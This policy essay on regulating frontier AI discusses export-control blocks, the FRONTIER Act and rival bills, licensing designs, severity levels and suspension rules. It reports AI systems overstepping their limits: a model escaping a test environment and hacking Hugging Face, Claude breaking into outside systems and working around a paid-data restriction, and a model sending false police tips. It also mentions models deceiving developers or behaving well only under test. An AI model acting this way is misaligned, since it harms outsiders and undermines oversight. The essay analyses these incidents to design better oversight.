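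Critics see the case as a warning about how a government can use such a power. Commerce went from an informal request, at most, to a worldwide shutdown. The release on 26 June suggests that it could have imposed a narrower restriction, such as a list of approved users, which might have kept Mythos available to network defenders from the start. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls export controls a "blunt tool" because they were designed for things that cross borders, not for access to a service.

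Secrecy also removes much of the general deterrence. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, which left rivals to guess whether restrictions would follow from a jailbreak, a slow reply to officials or a bad relationship with the administration.

The effect on cooperation could be worse. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. As in Scholz's game, a developer that saw a cooperating rival lose its best model three days after release might share less. But if Sacks is right, Anthropic had stopped cooperating by refusing to fix the problem, and the case would give other developers a reason to cooperate. They would have known which lesson to draw if the government had published its reasons.

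Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process "grounded in technical facts", but that this process did not meet those standards.

### Cutting off government business

Some people suspected a political motive because of an earlier dispute. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

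This resembled debarment but was much broader. When EPA suspended BP from new contracts, it did not stop other federal contractors from buying BP's fuel. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The judge pointed out that Hegseth had also considered using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply the military, which makes little sense if its technology was a threat.

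Not every court gave Anthropic quick relief. In April, an appeals court refused to pause the supply-chain label while it considered a challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a war. So even an unlawful ban can hurt a company for months, and Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue.

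Federal agencies can also use general laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and their safeguards. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Such an investigation belongs near the bottom of the pyramid. The FTC could argue that a company misled customers about safety, but consumer law was not written to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

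### A voluntary system backed by a threat

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

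In practice the system may be close to licensing anyway. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer can legally decline to take part, but after June it has to consider that Commerce might respond with another letter.

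The White House has since asked for more. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump, and by early December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. These steps rely on persuasion at the base of the pyramid and an improvised sanction at the top, with almost nothing between them, which is what Scott calls a broken pyramid. For example, a developer that hired a poor auditor would probably not expect Commerce to respond by shutting down its models.

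### What Congress might add

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would add some of the missing steps. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A company in the top group spends at least $9 million a day on AI development on average, so it could afford that fine for some time.

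The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon or through loss of control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, with notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only with fresh findings. Breaching an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

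Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could get a fast hearing, where Commerce would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk.

The Anthropic case would have gone differently under these rules. Commerce would have struggled to find an imminent catastrophe in the minor vulnerabilities Anthropic described, though what Sacks called a "cyber weapon" might have qualified. Officials might still have turned to export law by arguing that their concern was foreign spies rather than catastrophe.

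The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a revocable licence for independent verification organisations, which audit developers' models. Developers would not need a licence themselves, but they would risk fines and temporary orders. An auditor would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. It would also have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours about any imminent catastrophic risk it found. These rules would give auditors a strong reason to report bad news about the companies that pay them.

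Trahan published a revised version in November. It adds corrective orders, which could serve as a step between a fine and a shutdown. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors. The July version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but the revision sets a federal minimum and lets states go further.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two stronger proposals followed by early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It is the only one of the three that would create a true licence for frontier AI, so it is closest to the system the NRC and DEA use.

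Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to be able to switch off their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company without a working switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million.

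Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. It would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, and only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control. A judge would check the evidence before a shutdown rather than after, which would protect the company better but could delay action in an emergency. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

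None of these proposals is law, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the bills' chances, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January. Most bills also need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and the president can veto them.

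## What a frontier AI regulator would need

Before a US regulator could move frontier developers up an enforcement pyramid, Congress would have to create a licence or other permission that the regulator could withdraw. Proposals differ on whether the rules should apply to the model, the company that builds it or the private auditors who check the company's work.

### Licensing models

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that a new model can have dangerous abilities nobody expected, and that its spread is hard to stop after release. They wanted safety standards, registration and an authority with the power to enforce them, possibly through licences to develop or release frontier models.

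*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how separate licences for hardware, training and release might work. Under this scheme, Microsoft would have needed a licence for its data centre where OpenAI trained ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have needed one licence to train the model and another to release it. Smith favours licensing but warns that sprawling rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

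*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that developers should need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, and that data centres should need one if they can run more than 10^17 operations per second. A data centre at that limit would take about three years to train a model of 10^25 operations, so the data centre rule would also cover many operators that could not train a frontier model on their own. Companies would need a further licence to build applications on a licensed model.

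ControlAI also proposes banning AI systems that improve other AI systems. Frontier developers are already trying to automate much of their research, so read literally, the ban would put them all in breach, and the regulator could punish whichever company it liked.

Some senators want the federal government to be able to block AI models without setting up a full licensing system. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a September draft combined this power with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

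### Regulating the company

Model licences usually depend on a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold that California had been considering. Models of this type also improve when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Developers can also dispute whether the count should include a failed training run or the work of another model that generated the training data.

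Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. The regulator could then examine risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an insider sabotaging the company's safety systems.

The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be, so it is compatible with a licence. The DEA already takes this approach by registering wholesalers instead of approving each shipment. But a spending test would miss a small firm that stole a powerful model or copied one cheaply.

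### Licensing the auditors

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would license some auditors but not developers. The think tank FAI explains that a large developer's auditor would certify only that the company complied with its chosen safety framework. A very large developer would need a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. The bill treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether they do.

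Private auditors can pay more than the government for technical experts. A regulator can also revoke an auditor's licence without switching off anyone's model, which makes the threat more credible. But Arthur Andersen was also a private auditor, paid by its clients. Only about five companies would need a licensed verifier under the July bill, so a verifier that failed one of them could lose about a fifth of its potential clients. Congress's audit office would report every year on the verifiers' independence, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), but this would not remove the financial risk of failing a client.

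Some in the industry object for the opposite reason. One critic called the auditing regime in an earlier draft "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A regulator could combine these approaches by licensing each company, attaching conditions to its most dangerous models and leaving routine checks to auditors. Auditors alone cannot provide the pyramid's strongest sanctions, because they can report a dangerous model but have no power to stop it.

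### A licence in separate parts

If the regulator could only close a whole company, it would lack smaller sanctions, like a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a station off the air. A licence in four parts would give it those smaller sanctions.

| Part of the licence | What a suspension would stop | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New large training runs | The developer, which would fall behind its rivals |
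| Internal use | Staff and automated agents using an unreleased model | The developer's research teams |
| Release | Offering a model to the public | Customers, unless the ban covered only new ones |
| Compute | Renting or running large numbers of AI chips | The developer and its cloud provider |

A suspension of training is probably the most credible of these threats, because customers keep the models they already use. In that respect it resembles the ban on new audit clients that the SEC sought for Ernst & Young. The developer would lose a week of progress for each week of suspension, while its rivals carried on.

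A licence that covered only release would miss much of the danger. In Smith's example, a competing country steals an unreleased model from a poorly secured data centre. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a condition on sales to the public would not have applied.

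Internal use is harder to police, because the regulator needs information from inside the company to know whether staff have stopped using a model. If a developer defied an order, the regulator could use the compute part of the licence to tell the developer's cloud provider to cut off its compute. This would work less well against developers that own their data centres.

### Published severity levels

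Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 left other developers unsure which failures would bring the same response. The NRC avoids much of this uncertainty by publishing its severity levels with examples. The scale below illustrates how an AI regulator might do the same, though no government uses it.

| Level | Actual or likely consequences | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Catastrophic, or beyond the developer's control | A model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there | Emergency suspension |
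| II | Serious | A model breaks into a real company's systems during a test | Large fine and partial suspension |
| III | Moderate | A model gives police false evidence against a named person | Formal notice, and a fine unless the developer found and fixed the problem |
| IV | Slight, but more than minor | A model sends an outside organisation false information that nobody acts on | Recorded violation and a deadline for repairs |

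The levels have to reflect likely consequences as well as actual ones. Otherwise a developer whose safeguards had failed completely would get only a warning if, by luck, no harm resulted.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model submitted a tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip included a claim to recall seeing "someone matching the description" in the area and a request for the police to get in touch. It went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

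If Anthropic had held a licence with a condition barring models under test from sending false information to outsiders, Level IV would fit the tip best. The tip harmed nobody and named no suspect, though if detectives had read it, they might have wasted some hours looking for a witness who did not exist. A stricter regulator could argue for Level III because the harm was small only by luck. A randomly selected page could also have been a form for reporting an emergency.

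Anthropic found the tip itself on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later. It said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

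Under the NRC's method, those repairs would probably earn credit for correction. Credit for identification is more doubtful. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the NRC refused Holtec this credit partly because a proper check would have caught its problem sooner. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, who called the overall delay "unacceptable". Nine days would also break a 72-hour reporting rule, although current state laws probably do not require reports of anything so minor. A Level IV violation would bring no fine with or without these credits, but the regulator would check the repairs.

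Different facts would have changed the response:

| Change in the facts | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | IV | Recorded violation and a check on repairs |
| The police found the tip before Anthropic did | IV | Formal notice and an inspection of Anthropic's test logs |
| The same failure followed a warning from the regulator | III | Fine, and no live web access in tests until the regulator agrees |
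| Staff found the tip in July and hid it | III | Larger fine and an investigation of who knew |
| Senior executives told staff to hide it | II | Partial suspension, criminal referral and possible work bans |

Repetition is the hardest of these to judge. In July and September Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during security tests, which would be Level II on this scale. The false tip came 12 days before the first disclosure, so Anthropic had not yet had a public warning.

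Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers other failures, such as models working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. If the regulator counted each of these as a repeat violation, developers would have a reason to search their logs less carefully. The regulator could instead count everything found in one voluntary review as a single violation, unless the developer had already received a warning.

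The regulator would also need to check that a repair fixed the cause. Anthropic reported in September that its Mythos 5 model still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Cutting the internet connection makes the next test safer but does not change how the model behaves. The regulator might therefore have to withhold full credit for correction until retraining had worked.

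Concealment by a developer would escalate the regulator's response the most, because the regulator depends on what developers tell it. There is no sign of concealment in the Philadelphia case. If a model hid its actions from its own developer, the developer would not have been dishonest, but the model would be more dangerous than its tests suggested, so the regulator might restrict the model without fining the company.

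### Inspectors and incident reports

A developer cannot report an incident that it has not noticed. An inspector who worked at Anthropic full time, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at reactors, could have asked in August whether anyone had reviewed the July test logs. The inspector could also talk privately to safety staff and check who can copy the model weights.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a report when a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. But it would not let the Commerce Department demand documents or testimony to find out what happened, and it would not protect employees who report their employer. A regulator would need that investigative power and those protections, along with a way to learn about near misses. Aviation regulators collect many reports of near misses because people who report a mistake promptly almost always escape discipline.

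Good inspectors would be hard to hire because, as Smith points out, most machine-learning experts work in industry and universities. He suggests the Energy Department as one possible home for a licensing body, because its national laboratories already employ computing experts. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and let it pay experts above the normal government scale. The $100 million equals about 11 days of AI spending by the smallest company in the bill's top group, but the July version provided no money.

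ControlAI proposes funding the regulator through fees on the companies it oversees. Because so few companies would pay, the regulator might hesitate to suspend one if that meant losing its fee. Congress could prevent this by requiring companies to keep paying while suspended.

### Fines for very large companies

ABC News reports that President Trump described the September safety accord as "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no fine. State fines are not much more of a threat, since a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

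Suppose this developer could gain $500 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model two months early. If the regulator catches one in four such violations, the fine has to exceed $2 billion to deter them. A cap of 3 percent of turnover, as in the EU, would limit the fine to $1.5 billion. Suspending a model that earns $50 million a day would cost the developer $2 billion in 40 days, so the regulator could rely partly on suspension when the fine is too small.

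A fine capped at a percentage of turnover would also be very small for a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The cap could be based on the company's AI spending if that is higher than its revenue.

Under the Clean Air Act, modest fines achieved more when they rose steeply for plants that left problems unfixed. An AI regulator could set a low first fine for a Level III violation and raise it each month until the developer fixed the problem. Because courts may require a jury trial for such fines, the regulator would also need its own lawyers and the power to sue.

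### Emergency suspension with prompt review

A regulator may have to suspend a model on weak evidence. Suppose a ten-day suspension costs the developer and its customers $500 million, and the model could cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 percent. A rule requiring officials to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not would therefore be far too strict.

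But if officials suspended models whenever the risk was 1 percent, about 99 of every 100 suspensions would prove unnecessary. Developers therefore need a fast way to get a suspension lifted. Longer suspensions also need stronger evidence. In this example, a suspension of 45 days, the limit for a provisional order in the FRONTIER Act, would cost $2.25 billion, and the risk would have to be above 2.25 percent to justify it.

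One solution is to raise the standard of proof the longer a suspension lasts. Officials could suspend a model for a week on a written finding that stated the danger and what the developer had to fix. To extend the suspension, they would have to persuade an independent judge advised by technical experts cleared to see secret evidence. If the agency failed to arrange a hearing in time, the developer could go straight to court, a guarantee that the pharmacies that waited months for a DEA judge did not have.

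Congress would need to write the power to suspend a licence into the licensing law. The general rules on federal licences waive the usual warning when public safety requires it, but they do not give an agency the power to suspend one.

### Customers who depend on a suspended model

The June 2026 shutdown cut off organisations that used Mythos to defend computer systems. If a hospital or power company depended on a model in the same way, a regulator might not dare to suspend it. A continuity plan would protect those customers and make the threat of suspension more believable.

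The licence could require each developer to keep an older, approved model ready to take over, with enough computing power to serve essential customers for a month. Those customers would test switching to it once a year. The regulator could also agree in advance on a list of users who may keep access under closer monitoring, like the list Commerce approved two weeks after its first letter.

An older model does not help if it has the same flaw, so essential customers would also need to be able to switch to another developer. They could not build everything around one company's product, and staying ready to switch would cost them money every year for an emergency that might never happen.

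### A route to prosecutors

Most incidents would not justify a criminal referral. The Philadelphia tip came from careless instructions, and prosecuting an engineer for them would discourage colleagues from reporting the next mistake. Referral is appropriate when a developer lies to the regulator, destroys logs or keeps a model running in defiance of a suspension.

The law could require a named executive to certify each safety report after making reasonable checks. Prosecutors would then know who was responsible, and the executive could not leave the matter to "dependable subordinates", as John Park did with the rodent infestation in his company's warehouses. To encourage employees to keep reporting problems, the regulator and the Justice Department could agree in writing not to prosecute those who promptly report their own honest mistakes. A promise from the regulator alone would give employees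 little protection, because the regulator does not control prosecutors.

The regulator would also need the power to bar from safety-critical jobs anyone who deceived it. Without such a ban, an executive who deceived the regulator could move to a rival developer, as an engineer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant moved to another reactor.

### Protection from political use

Officials who can suspend a model could use that power to punish a company for criticising the government. In August 2026, a federal court found that the administration had used its contracting powers to retaliate against Anthropic for such criticism. A licensing system would give officials a more direct way to retaliate.

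ControlAI proposes a commission whose members serve staggered terms and come in roughly equal numbers from both parties. This structure would protect developers less than it once would have, because the Supreme Court ended agency officials' protection against removal in June 2026. A president could now probably dismiss commissioners who refused to punish a developer that had criticized the president.

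A regulator created by statute would be harder to abolish than one created by executive order. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed under an executive order, and in January 2025 the US government dissolved it by departmental memo while it was investigating a major breach of phone companies.

Procedural rules may protect developers better than job security for officials does. The rules could require the regulator to publish its reasons, with secret details removed, and to record any contact with the White House or rival companies about a case. They could also require it to run the same test on competing models before extending a suspension. In June, such a test would have shown whether weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, as Anthropic later said they could. If so, the regulator would have had to restrict those models too or explain why Fable was different.

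### When the first violation could be the last

Gradual escalation depends on the regulator having another chance to act after each violation. If each violation carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, a regulator that suspends a developer only after its fourth violation accepts a total risk of almost 4 percent. Punishment after a catastrophe does not solve this, because a company whose model caused $1 trillion of damage probably could not pay for it.

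The usual reply is to start high on the pyramid where the possible harm is irreversible, as Baldwin and Black would allow. The NRC similarly closed Peach Bottom without waiting for an accident. An AI regulator could automatically stop a release, even on a first offence, if the developer had skipped a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. It would keep gradual escalation for low-risk failures, such as an incomplete report.

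This works only if the regulator can recognise the dangerous failures in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Early experiments also suggest that a model might deceive its developer to keep its original goals, though it is unclear how well these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass every check and still cause a catastrophe.

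The best argument for ControlAI's outright bans is that a regulator has no good basis for licensing a type of system if nobody can tell whether it is safe. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to write a ban that covers the dangerous systems without also stopping a lot of useful research.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can download and modify them. Revoking the licence afterwards would stop the developer's next model, but it would leave existing copies running on other people's computers. The regulator could tell large cloud companies not to host the model, which would make large-scale use harder but would not prevent smaller-scale use.

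Almost all useful control over open-weight models comes before the weights are released. A regulator could require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for several months first, while outsiders looked for dangerous abilities and the developer could still switch it off. This requirement would delay researchers and small companies that need the weights, and it would achieve little if a foreign developer had already published a similar model.

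### Developers that move abroad

A developer might avoid a strict US licence by moving to another country. A US regulator could partly address this by barring a foreign developer from selling to American customers until it accepted inspections, much as the FDA used an import ban against Ranbaxy. Moving would then be expensive for any company that earned much of its revenue in the United States.

Blocking sales would not stop a company from training a dangerous model overseas and using it there. A compute licence might help if it covered American cloud companies' foreign data centres, but a developer could turn to foreign suppliers instead. The regulator would also need agreements with other governments, which could take years to negotiate.

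### A market with few developers

With only five to ten companies at the frontier, an AI regulator might be as reluctant to suspend one as the DEA has been to suspend the largest drug wholesalers, and developers would know this. Suspending one company would also help its competitors, which gives companies a reason to complain to the regulator about one another.

Having few developers also has advantages for the regulator. The NRC oversees 95 reactors with at least two resident inspectors at each site, so five to ten developers should be manageable if the government can hire the experts. Customers can also switch AI models faster than a city can replace a power station, if they have prepared. The threat of suspension would be weakest if several developers shared the same flaw, because suspending them all could leave customers without an alternative. The regulator might then have to leave existing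 models running under closer monitoring and suspend only the training of new ones.
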